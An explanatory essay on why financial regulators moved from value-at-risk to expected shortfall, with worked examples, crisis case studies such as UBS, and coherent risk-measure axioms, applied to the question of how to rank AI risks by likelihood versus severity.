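# What financial regulation's move away from value-at-risk implies for prioritizing AI risks by likelihood

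## Value-at-risk and ranking by likelihood

Value-at-risk, or VaR, measures how much money a bank or an investor might lose over a short period, such as a day or two weeks. It is the amount that losses have a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. From the late 1990s, bank regulators relied on it to decide how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when losses at large banks far exceeded their VaR figures, regulators resolved to replace it with expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst few percent of outcomes. The standard criticism of VaR is that it ignores how large the losses are in those outcomes.

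People who list the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can rank them by likelihood. Such a ranking appears to share VaR's fault, since it places a common nuisance above a rare disaster, however large the disaster. If it does, the remedy that bank regulators chose might also work for AI. That depends on what VaR and a ranking by likelihood each compute.

### Losses and bank capital

A bank that owns a fixed set of shares and bonds can assign a probability to each amount it might lose on them over the next ten trading days. These probabilities form the loss distribution, in which a profit counts as a negative loss. A percentile is a point on this distribution. For example, 99% of outcomes lie at or below the 99th percentile. The tail consists of the largest and least likely losses, those beyond some high percentile.

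A bank covers such losses from its capital, which is mostly shareholders' money rather than money owed to depositors. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) explains why governments do not let banks decide how much capital to hold. A bank's main assets are loans, which it can sell quickly only at a steep discount, so a bank could once fail because too many frightened depositors withdrew their money at the same time. Deposit insurance and emergency lending by central banks dealt with these runs, but they also left depositors with no reason to check whether their bank was sound, so regulators set minimum capital requirements.

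The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international version of these requirements. The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries created it after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. Its standards have no legal force until member countries turn them into national law. Its first capital accord, in 1988, dealt with credit risk (the risk that borrowers do not repay) and had no specific capital requirement for market risk (the risk that prices move against the bank).

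### From J.P. Morgan to the 1996 rules

VaR is older than its name. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reset securities firms' capital requirements to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer in the 30 days the Commission allowed for winding it up. Holton counts this as a rudimentary VaR. He also traces VaR's ancestry to 1952, when the economist A. D. Roy proposed choosing investments by an upper bound on the probability that the return would fall below some "catastrophic return". Roy fixed a bad outcome and asked how probable it was, which is the question a ranking by likelihood answers.

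Banks developed the modern form of value-at-risk. By the 1980s, a large bank had separate desks trading bonds, currencies and options, each with its own measure of risk, and nobody could add the measures together. In the late 1980s, J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide system that tracked several hundred prices and rates and summarized the bank's position in one figure. From 1990, that figure went into a report for the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting in New York, and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. Clients saw a demonstration at a 1993 conference and asked to buy the system. Till Guldimann, one of its architects, suggested giving the method away.

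J.P. Morgan released its value-at-risk model in October 1994 under the name RiskMetrics. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes the release as a fifty-page technical document with a free set of data on volatilities and correlations, and says the model became the benchmark for measuring financial risk. In Holton's view, RiskMetrics contributed publicity rather than a technical breakthrough.

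Dowd and Blake (2006), in *After VAR*, list the attractions of value-at-risk. It works for any kind of investment, accounts for positions that offset each other, attaches a probability to the loss, and expresses the loss in "lost money", a unit that any board member understands. Ranking AI risks by probability has some of the same advantages. Everyone knows what 30% means, and probability puts a cyberattack and a chatbot's bad medical advice on the same scale.

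Regulators followed the banks in adopting VaR. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a fixed formula for market risk, and commentators objected that many banks already had better models. A revised proposal in April 1995 let banks use those models. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gives the final terms. A bank had to compute VaR every day at the 99th percentile, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least a year of market data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days. American agencies published a matching rule that September, according to *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) from the OCC, the federal office that supervises national banks.

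Banks disliked the multiplication by three, and some told the Committee that their models were precise enough to do without it. The Committee kept it, writing that market prices often have "fat tails" that the usual statistical simplifications miss, that the past is not always a good guide to the future, and that models cannot adequately capture the risk of exceptional events. So the regulators who put VaR into the rules already distrusted it in the tail, and they used the multiplier to allow for that. The allowance was crude because multiplying by three only scales the percentile figure, which leaves a figure of zero unchanged.

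### What the number means

Holton uses "VaR" loosely, for a whole family of measures that includes the standard deviation. The narrower sense is the one in the 1996 rules and the one that critics attack. *Adaptive Insurance Reserving with CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (2025) gives the usual definition. For an uncertain loss L and a confidence level α, such as 0.99:

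VaR of L at level α = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

Here P(L ≤ ℓ) is the probability of losing ℓ or less. This probability accumulates as ℓ rises from the smallest possible loss, and the VaR is the first loss at which it reaches α.

GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, an article from the time of the new rules, explains that if the ten-day, 99% VaR is $100, the bank should expect to lose more than $100 in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The $100 is closer to the least the bank can lose in that one bad period, though a hurried reader may take it for the most the bank can lose. Dowd and Blake say that VaR gives the most one can lose if no tail event happens, but no information about what one loses if it does.

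They add that a measure that leaves out the far tail gives people a reason to move losses there. Suppose a bank judges a trader by VaR. The trader can sell options that bring in a small, steady income but on rare occasions lose a very large amount. If that loss is improbable enough, it lies beyond the percentile and doesn't affect the VaR, while the income increases the trader's bonus.

### One curve, read two ways

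Value-at-risk (VaR) and likelihood can both be read from a curve that shows, for each size of loss, the probability of losing more than that. VaR is the loss at a chosen probability, so the 99% VaR is the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. Ranking by likelihood instead starts with a chosen size of harm and uses the curve to find the probability of exceeding it.

Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, treat the two quantities as inverses of each other. The exact relation, for any amount t, is this:

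VaR of L at level α is at most t exactly when P(L > t) ≤ 1 − α

VaR is the smallest amount t that satisfies P(L ≤ t) ≥ α. Since P(L ≤ t) never falls as t grows, every larger amount satisfies the condition too. An amount t is therefore at or above VaR exactly when P(L ≤ t) ≥ α, which is the same as P(L > t) ≤ 1 − α. So requiring a trading desk to keep its 99% VaR at or below $10 million is the same as requiring it to keep the chance of losing more than $10 million at or below 1%.

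The translation also works for AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pooled expert judgments over several rounds, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By the relation above, a risk with more than a 10% chance of passing that threshold has a 90% VaR beyond it. Neither the probability nor the VaR distinguishes a risk that would cause just over $100 billion in losses from one that would kill most of humanity.

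Formulas from Norton and colleagues can be used to compare two loss distributions that have the same VaR but very different chances of an extreme loss. The first is exponential, the textbook case of a thin tail, scaled so that the chance of losing more than $10 million is 1%. The second is a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses can be so large that a few of them dominate the average. With a minimum loss of $1 million and an exponent of 2, it also has a 1% chance of a loss above $10 million. Both therefore have a 99% VaR of $10 million and rank equally by the likelihood of exceeding it. But the chance of losing more than $100 million is one in 10,000 under the Pareto distribution and one in a hundred billion billion under the exponential.

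Expected shortfall restores the size of the tail to a risk measure stated in money. A less well-known measure, the "buffered" probability, does the same for one stated as a probability. It is roughly the share of outcomes, counting from the worst, whose average loss equals a chosen size. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) motivates it by noting that a decision-maker may need the answer as a probability and may not know what to do with an average loss. Someone who prefers to discuss AI risk in probabilities could therefore keep doing so and still account for severity.

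### Three rules that are easy to confuse

VaR and likelihood can rank the same risks differently, even though both are read from the same curve. Critics who say that AI assessors are "using VaR" can also mean quite different practices. An example with two risks, each over the coming year, helps distinguish these practices.

Risk A has a 30% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and Risk B has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Each otherwise costs nothing.

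A ranks first by likelihood, at 30% against 0.5% for B, and also by 99% VaR. A's VaR is $10 million because the chance that A costs nothing is only 70%, short of the required 99%. B's VaR is zero because the chance that B costs nothing is 99.5%. But B ranks first by expected harm, the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities, at $500 million against $3 million for A. Multiplying B's loss by a thousand would raise its expected harm a thousandfold without changing its likelihood or VaR.

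Ranking A and B by probability gives the same order as ranking them by the loss at a fixed percentile. The two methods give different orders once we add risk C, which has a 5% chance of a $20 million loss.

| | A: 30% chance of $10 million | B: 0.5% chance of $100 billion | C: 5% chance of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Survives a 1% probability cut-off? | Yes | No | Yes |
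| 99% VaR | $10 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Expected harm | $3 million | $500 million | $1 million |

Ranking by probability gives A, C, B. It ignores size throughout, even between A and C, neither of which is rare. But B stays on the list, so someone who reads the whole list may still decide to worry about it.

Unlike ranking by likelihood, a probability cut-off excludes unlikely risks entirely but leaves the order of the rest open. With a cut-off of 1%, B is excluded and nobody reconsiders it, but an assessor can still rank A and C by expected harm or anything else.

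Ranking by the loss at a fixed percentile gives C, A, B. C ranks above A because its loss is larger, but size counts only if the loss is probable enough to reach the percentile. For one-off risks like these, a 99% VaR excludes any loss with a probability below 1%. VaR is therefore a better measure than likelihood alone for moderately rare risks, but no better for very rare ones.

A defender of either measure could reply that the example uses the wrong settings. At a 99.9% confidence level, B's VaR is $100 billion instead of zero. A likelihood ranking that counts only losses above $1 billion puts B first, since A and C can never lose that much. This is a fair reply. Dowd and Blake themselves say that one might set the confidence level well above 99% for low-probability, high-impact risks, and the expert panel's threshold of a million deaths is similarly high. Ranking AI risks by the probability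 of catastrophe is much less open to the criticism than ranking them by the probability of any harm. But the same defect remains for larger losses. With a $1 billion threshold, a $100 billion disaster and a $100 trillion disaster rank equally if they are equally probable.

Bank supervisors use VaR mainly as a total for everything a bank holds, while a list of AI risks compares one risk with another. VaR has the same problem when used as a total. Someone exposed to both A and B has a 99% VaR of $10 million, the same as for A alone, because there is a 99.5% chance that B does not happen, and in that case the loss is at most $10 million. Tripling that figure, as under the 1996 rule, would mean setting aside $30 million for a possible loss of $100 billion.

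### The argument from finance to AI

Ranking by expected harm was enough to put B first in the example, and several writers on AI already define risk in a similar way. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of the harm a system causes. It derives this from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition that combines likelihood with the size of the consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also defines risk by likelihood and severity together. Since both definitions include severity, the complaint about likelihood must be about how people rank risks in practice.

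Researchers have begun to apply financial risk measures to AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers and regulators can learn from finance, insurance and other sectors. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, presents both VaR and expected shortfall as ways to measure the effects of adding AI to one stage of a firm's longer process, such as a delivery chain. He notes the criticism that VaR ignores the shape of the distribution beyond its cut-off. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which covers AI agents in the financial system, goes further by using expected shortfall as its tail statistic.

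The reasoning that would justify such a transfer, and extend it to the ranking of AI risks in general, has four premises:

1. VaR failed in the crisis because it ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold.
2. Bank regulators replaced it with expected shortfall for that reason.
3. Ranking AI risks by likelihood has the same defect.
4. The remedy carries over from bank losses to harms from AI.

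Anyone who ranks AI risks should use a measure that accounts for how bad the rare, extreme outcomes would be, instead of sorting the risks by likelihood.

The arithmetic of A and B supports premise 3 without any help from banking, at least for lists with a low threshold of harm. Even if premises 1 and 2 turned out to be historically wrong, likelihood would still be a poor way to rank those two risks. The history could add evidence that the omission does damage in practice, and that an institution with real money at stake found a replacement it could operate. The timing complicates even that evidence, because knowing about VaR's defect had evidently not been enough to displace it. In 2006, before the crisis, Dowd and Blake were already calling VaR "effectively discredited" on the strength of theoretical work from the 1990s, yet it was still the most widely used measure of financial risk.

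Premise 4 is the most demanding. A bank can estimate its loss distribution from years of daily prices, and the 1996 rules required at least one year of them. Perrier proposes borrowing distributions from comparable technologies because there is so little data on harm from AI. His worked example is a warehouse, where harm is easier to measure because one can count late parcels.

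## What value-at-risk missed in 2007 and 2008

According to Premise 1, VaR failed in the crisis because it omits the size of extreme losses. But VaR can also be too low when its price data come from a calm period, and a VaR limit can encourage traders to take on the risk of extreme losses, whose size it doesn't measure. Expected shortfall (ES) includes the size of these losses, but it doesn't fix calm data, and it corrects the traders' incentive only if the data are good. So it matters how much of the damage came from the omission itself.

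### The mortgage securities at UBS

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its assets by $18.7 billion in 2007 and by another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. In April 2008 the bank gave its shareholders a long account of what had gone wrong, based on an investigation by its own lawyers and internal auditors, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's banking regulator, also investigated and confirmed the bank's conclusions in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). By then the write-downs had reached $42.8 billion.

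About half of that, $21.7 billion, came from "super senior" securities. To make these, banks first pooled American home loans, many of them subprime (made to borrowers with poor credit), and sold securities that paid out as the homeowners paid. They then pooled those securities into a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and divided it into slices. Defaults hit the lowest slice first and the super senior slice last. Rating agencies gave the super senior slice AAA, their highest grade, and it paid very little interest because almost everyone thought it was safe. UBS held about $50 billion of these slices. Some were its own that it had failed to sell, but it also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, as Salmon points out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

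UBS's report to shareholders, summarized in The Economist's *Wealth Mismanagement* (2008), explains why these holdings hardly affected VaR. The bank's risk controllers calculated VaR from past price movements and chose the price history for each security by its rating. For a super senior slice, they used the history of AAA products of its type, whose prices had barely moved in five years, so even an unhedged slice added little to VaR. A hedged slice added nothing, because the bank subtracted hedges from the positions they covered and reported only the remainder. Yet many of the hedges covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a holding's value, which on a $1 billion holding is at most $40 million.

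Nobody checked the underlying loans, and the trading desk's systems did not even record the homeowners' credit scores or the year they borrowed. According to The Economist, the chairman and chief executive first saw a full picture of the bank's subprime holdings on August 6, 2007, when it was too late to do much about them.

Expected shortfall, the average of the worst few percent of losses, would not have helped here. If AAA prices hardly move for five years, that average is also close to zero, and it is exactly zero for a position that the bank has netted to zero.

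UBS's top executives relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate a bank's loss in a specified severe event. These tests don't use a percentile, but they did no better than value-at-risk. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the events in the tests were far too mild and that the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. It attributed the losses to a chain of bad decisions rather than any single factor.

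In its report for the first quarter of 2008, UBS said it had removed US mortgage exposures from its daily VaR because VaR was an inadequate measure for positions it could not readily sell (quoted in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*).

### Counting the bad days

Banks back-test VaR by comparing each day's VaR with the trading result that follows. Losses should exceed a 99% daily VaR on about 1% of trading days, or two or three times a year. Published counts of these losses are hard to compare because most US banks reported a 95% VaR, as *Exceptions to the rule* notes. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) avoids this problem by using confidential daily data, all at the 99% level, that five large US banks had given to the Federal Reserve.

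Before June 2007, most of these five banks almost never lost more than their VaR. Their VaR figures were too cautious, at roughly twice the true 99th percentile of their losses. From June 2007 onwards, three of the banks had losses above VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. At 10%, a bank exceeds its VaR about 25 times a year instead of the expected two or three. *A Fundamental Review of Capital Charges Associated with Trading Activities* (Johnson 2011), a Bank of Canada article, reports that UBS exceeded its VaR on 25 days in the last quarter of 2008 alone, 40 times the expected number.

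The counts show that the banks' estimates were bad, but they give premise 1 little support. Losses exceed a correct 99% VaR on 1% of days, however large those losses are. If a bank's losses exceed its reported 99% VaR on 10% of days, the bank has misestimated the percentile, and its figure is closer to a 90% VaR.

O'Brien and Szerszeń trace the error to slow updating. The banks drew on one to five years of price history and added new prices about a month late on average, so their VaR figures took months to catch up with the turmoil. For comparison, the two economists calculated a VaR from each bank's daily profits and losses with a GARCH model, which raises its forecast of volatility soon after a turbulent day. Losses still exceeded this VaR too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own figures, and the days when they did no longer came in clusters. Banks could therefore have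 improved their VaR without abandoning the measure. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the study past the crisis and found that the banks' figures had become too high again, as one would expect of a measure based on the previous few years.

The 2014 study also tested expected shortfall. Before the crisis, estimates of it based on the banks' profits and losses were reasonably close to the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR. During the crisis, the estimates were too low. *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) rates statistical models designed for extreme losses more favorably than the 2014 study does, and concludes that one of them would have protected banks' trading portfolios in 2008. Both studies attribute the problem to how banks estimated the distribution of profits and losses.

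*Exceptions to the rule*, published in *Risk*, concluded that the number of days on which a bank's losses exceeded VaR could not be used to predict which banks would fail. One likely reason is that the count, like VaR itself, doesn't measure how far losses go beyond the threshold. By this count, a bank with ten losses slightly above VaR looks worse than a bank with a single ruinous one.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

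In August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value so far that year. David Viniar, the firm's chief financial officer, explained that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical result lies from the average, so a loss of 25 standard deviations is about 25 times as far from the average as a typical result.

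Commentators guessed that a daily loss of 25 standard deviations should occur once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the frequency in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, assuming that losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Under that assumption, a loss of at least two standard deviations occurs about once in 44 trading days, one of at least five occurs once in nearly 14,000 years, and one of at least eight occurs once in more than six trillion years, far longer than the universe has existed. A loss of at least 25 standard deviations occurs once in 1.3 × 10^135 years. Dowd and colleagues suggested that investors choose whether to believe that their money managers were incredibly unlucky or that they were incompetent.

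A better conclusion is that the bell curve was wrong. The former options trader Nassim Taleb makes this argument about an earlier case in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners excused themselves by calling the loss a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb replies that such an event is evidence against the model. Even someone who had seen only one chance in ten billion that the bell curve was wrong would then have to reject it. Yet the economist John Kay recounts that Viniar's successor at Goldman made a similar claim when Switzerland unpegged the franc, reporting a move of more than 20 standard deviations.

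Heavy tails can raise the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss by a factor of more than 10^100. Dowd and colleagues dismissed them in a footnote, writing that even an increase of that size would leave the event impossible for practical purposes. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a textbook heavy-tailed curve, such a loss has a chance of about 1 in 74,000 on any day, or once in roughly 300 years. Several in a row remain hard to explain unless volatility had jumped, in which case the standard deviation Goldman was using came from quieter times.

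Both explanations concern the loss distribution that Goldman assumed, and they apply whether the firm summarized that distribution by a percentile (VaR) or by the average loss beyond that percentile (expected shortfall, or ES). Under a normal distribution the two measures are almost the same, with the 99% VaR 2.33 standard deviations from the average and the 99% ES 2.67.

### What regulators blamed

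In March 2009, the British financial regulator published *The Turner Review*, named after the regulator's chairman, Adair Turner. Its section on "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths" focuses on VaR and makes three criticisms. First, banks often used only about a year of data, which made VaR procyclical: it fell in calm periods, encouraging banks to take larger positions, then rose once markets were already in trouble. Second, short histories and the assumption that returns follow a bell curve led banks to underestimate the probability of extreme losses. Third, each bank assumed that its own trades did not affect the market, although many banks selling at the same time would push prices down, so risk to the whole system could be highest when measured risk was lowest.

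The resulting capital requirements for market risk were tiny, ranging from 0.1% to 1.1% of trading assets at four banks in 2007. At the bank with 0.1%, trading assets made up 57% of total assets, and a 0.1% fall in their value would have used up that capital.

The international standard-setters gave their own list in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013). According to the Committee, the ten-day VaR of the 1996 rules:

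- captured credit risk badly;
- captured market liquidity risk badly, meaning the risk that a bank cannot sell or hedge a position without moving its price;
- gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk;
- captured basis risk badly, which is the risk that a hedge and the position it covers stop moving together; and
- was procyclical, because it relied on fairly recent data.

Only the incentive to take on tail risk arises because VaR does not measure the size of extreme losses. The banks' models left out or simplified credit, liquidity and basis risk, and procyclicality comes from the choice of data. The omissions were expensive. Johnson cites a British study of ten large international banks in which more than 85% of trading-book losses came from credit exposures. On liquidity, the 1996 rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days. UBS's staff had expected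 to sell one portfolio of highly rated securities within a month. When they could not, the bank wrote down almost $2 billion on its liquidity reserves.

The list does not settle the matter, because it does not show how much each item mattered. The Committee separately stated that VaR cannot capture tail risk, and gave this as its reason for proposing ES. Johnson calls the failure to capture extreme losses arguably the most critical shortcoming of the banks' models, but he suggests three causes: data that included too little market stress, a measure that does not show how far losses exceed it, and risk factors missing from the models.

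One of his examples, the spread on AAA-rated super senior securities backed by commercial mortgages, allows a comparison of the first two causes. The spread is the extra interest these securities paid over US government bonds, and it rises when their price falls. From 2004 to the end of 2007 it averaged 85 basis points (0.85 percentage points), with a standard deviation of 25. In 2008 it went above 1,400 basis points.

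Here is what someone who knew only the calm years might have forecast:

| Forecast from the 2004–2007 figures | Rise above the average spread, in basis points |
|---|---|
| 99% VaR, bell curve | 58 |
| 99% ES, bell curve | 67 |
| 99% ES, Student's t with three degrees of freedom | 101 |
| What happened in 2008 | more than 1,300 |

This calculation is rough because it treats the spread as a single draw from a fixed distribution, but the gap is too wide for refinements to close. Replacing VaR with ES adds 9 basis points to a forecast that was too low by more than 1,200, and assuming heavier tails adds another 34. Almost all of the error comes from the years the data covered.

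The same could happen with AI risks. If an assessor averages their severity instead of ranking them by likelihood, but takes the severities from a few uneventful years, the assessor will also miss any kind of catastrophe that didn't occur in those years.

### A trader who sells crash insurance

The choice of measure matters much more when the people under a VaR limit can respond to it. Suppose Dowd and Blake's option-selling trader sells options that pay out only if the stock market falls by more than 20% within a month, in effect selling insurance against a crash. Traders call such options deep out-of-the-money because the market has to move a long way before they pay anything.

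Suppose the chance of a crash is 0.5% in any month, buyers pay the bank $1 million each month for the options, and the bank owes them $300 million if the crash comes. In 199 months out of 200, the bank keeps its $1 million. In the other month it loses $299 million. Its average loss is half a million dollars a month.

A 99% VaR doesn't capture the loss from a crash, because crashes make up only the worst 0.5% of outcomes. The outcome at the 99th percentile is still a $1 million profit. If the trader sells ten times as many options, that profit rises to $10 million, and the position looks even safer.

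| | Original position | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Result in an ordinary month | $1 million profit | $10 million profit |
| Result in a crash | $299 million loss | $2.99 billion loss |
| 99% VaR | $1 million profit | $10 million profit |
| 99% ES | $149 million loss | $1.49 billion loss |

The trader has an 83% chance of getting through three years without a crash and collecting a bonus on the profits each year. A higher confidence level does not remove the temptation. With a 99.9% VaR, the trader can sell options that pay out only in a still larger crash, which has a probability of 0.05%. Real options are a little harder to hide, because their price rises as the market begins to fall and a daily VaR picks up some of that movement.

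Expected shortfall (ES) reveals the trade's risk, and a limit on ES would stop the trader from making the trade ten times larger. But this works only if the bank's model includes the crash. Three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied calculated VaR by applying past market movements to their current holdings. If the market never fell by 20% in a month during the years they used, ES calculated the same way would also show a $1 million profit.

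The problem can also arise without a dishonest trader. In a 2001 theoretical paper, *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro modelled an investor who wants to do as well as possible but must keep the probability of ending below a certain level of wealth under, say, 1%. The investor meets the limit by buying protection against moderately bad outcomes, which keeps wealth exactly at the required level in those cases. Protection against the worst outcomes costs the most, and the rule allows the investor to go without it in 1% of cases. The investor therefore leaves the worst cases uncovered, and in those cases ends up poorer than an investor with no VaR limit.

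How much this incentive contributed to the crisis is harder to establish. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bigger bonus. They believed the bank was well protected. But like a seller of crash insurance, UBS earned a small, steady income from its super senior holdings and stood to lose a very large amount in a bad enough year. The income per dollar was so low that the bank needed enormous holdings to make the business worthwhile. It could build them because they used little of its VaR limit and most business lines had no cap on their nominal size. Pay at the bank also rewarded short-term profit. Under these conditions, a risk that VaR leaves out can grow without anyone intending to exploit the omission.

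### The warnings, and the defence of VaR

Critics had described most of this in advance. In 1997 Taleb debated VaR in print with Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on it. Taleb argued that nobody could estimate the probability of rare events from the data banks had, and that a precise-looking figure would lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Jorion answered that VaR gave a rough idea of the range of gains and losses, which he considered better than having no idea, and that it was never supposed to describe the worst possible outcome.

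In 2001 Jon Danielsson and six other academics wrote *An Academic Response to Basel II*, a reply to proposals for a new capital accord. They objected that VaR treats market risk as something that happens to banks from outside, like the weather, when the banks' own reactions help to create it. If many banks work under similar limits, a fall in prices can force them to sell together and cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. They also warned against relying on rating agencies. Johnson cites a similar warning about herding by Avinash Persaud from the same year.

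The evidence on herding is mixed. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the VaR figures of the five banks they studied rose together during the crisis, but only gradually, over months. They doubt that such slow increases could have produced the strong feedback that these theories predict.

Some evidence also supports Jorion's defence of VaR, that the fault lies with people who expect too much of it. According to Johnson, the 1996 rules seemed to give banks enough capital to withstand the volatile markets of 1998, when trading books still consisted mostly of simple products. Afterwards, banks filled their trading books with securitized credit and measured it with historical data that were a poor guide to its risk. On this view, UBS misused VaR when it treated a slice of a subprime CDO like any other AAA product, and it would have misused ES in the same way.

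However, misuse cannot explain Basak and Shapiro's result. The investor in their model knows the true probabilities and obeys the value-at-risk limit exactly, but still loses more in the worst cases than an investor with no limit.

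## Expected shortfall and coherent risk measures

Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) describe the same group of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. VaR is the smallest loss in that group and ES is the average loss. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, thought it strange that risk managers most often ask for the smallest loss, when it is more natural to ask for the average.

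Suppose a bank has a record of 1,000 trading results. To estimate its 99% ES, it averages the ten largest losses. Its 99% VaR is roughly the smallest of those ten.

For a loss L with a known distribution, the definition is:

ES of L at level α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ (VaR of L at level u) du, with u running from α to 1

Expected shortfall (ES) at level α is the average of value-at-risk (VaR) over all levels from α to 100%, so it is never smaller than VaR at level α.

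We can apply this formula to the earlier example of risk A, a 30% chance of losing $10 million, and risk B, a 0.5% chance of losing $100 billion. A's VaR is $10 million at every level from 99% to 100%, so its 99% ES is also $10 million. B's VaR is zero up to the 99.5% level and $100 billion above it, so its 99% ES is $50 billion. B's ES is 5,000 times A's, which reverses the ranking by VaR.

A common shorthand describes ES as the average loss when the loss exceeds VaR. This gives the right number for smooth distributions, but not for a one-off risk like B. B's 99% VaR is zero, so its average loss above VaR is $100 billion. Its average loss at or above VaR is only $500 million, because every outcome is at or above zero. Neither figure is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which is what ES measures. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several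 definitions and warned that careless ones can lose ES's mathematical advantages when the distribution has jumps, as B's does. People often state AI risks as one-off events with a probability, so ES for these risks needs to be calculated directly as the average of the worst 1%.

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, give an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret:

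ES of L at level α = the smallest value, over all amounts z, of z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/(1 − α)

Here E means the average, and z can be read as a reserve. At the 99% level, each dollar of expected loss beyond the reserve counts as $100. For A, the cheapest choice is a reserve of $10 million, which covers the whole loss. For B, the cheapest choice is no reserve, because the expected uncovered loss of $500 million counts as $50 billion, while a full reserve would cost $100 billion.

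### Four axioms

Before mathematicians had settled on ES, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms that a good risk measure should satisfy, and called any measure that satisfies all four "coherent". The reasons for the axioms are easiest to see if the measured risk is the amount of money a bank must set aside before its supervisor will accept its position. Below, L and M are two uncertain losses and ρ(L) is the measured risk of L.

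- Monotonicity: if L is no larger than M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M). A position that never loses less than another needs at least as much money behind it.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any fixed amount c. If a bank will certainly have to pay an extra $5 million, it needs exactly $5 million more.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any k ≥ 0. Doubling every possible loss doubles the money needed, and counting in cents instead of dollars changes nothing but the unit.
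- Subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M). Money that is enough for two positions separately is enough for both together.

Acerbi and Tasche defend subadditivity using the example of a bank with several branches. If a supervisor sets each branch's capital based on its own risk, the total should be enough for the whole bank. Without subadditivity, the total might be too low, and a bank could reduce its capital requirement by dividing itself into more branches on paper.

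Even the monotonicity axiom, which may look obvious, rules out a popular measure of risk, average cost plus variance. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives the example of a robot that uses this measure to choose between two controllers, given four equally likely disturbances. The first controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more and sometimes costs less. But its average plus variance is 3.75, against about 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second because variance counts an unusually low cost as risk.

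VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. For this reason, Acerbi and Tasche declined to call it a risk measure at all, and compared using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. They said they would give up the axioms if someone proposed a better set.

### Two loans

Suppose a bank lends 100 to each of two borrowers. Each has a 4% chance of defaulting, independently of the other, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. The table also shows what happens if the bank lends the whole 200 to one of them.

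| | One loan of 100 | Two loans of 100 | One loan of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no loss | 96% | 92.16% | 96% |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 95% ES | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is above 95%. For the two loans together that chance falls to 92.16%, so the VaR, and with it the capital the bank needs, rises to 100. This gives the bank a reason to lend everything to one borrower, which would bring both figures back to zero.

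The worst 5% of outcomes for a single loan consist of the 4% in which the borrower defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens. The ES is therefore (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. With two loans, both borrowers default in 0.16% of cases, and the remaining 4.84% of the worst outcomes have one default each. The ES is then (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2. It would be 160 if all the money went to one borrower, which is also the total for the two loans measured separately, so spreading the money lowers the measured risk.

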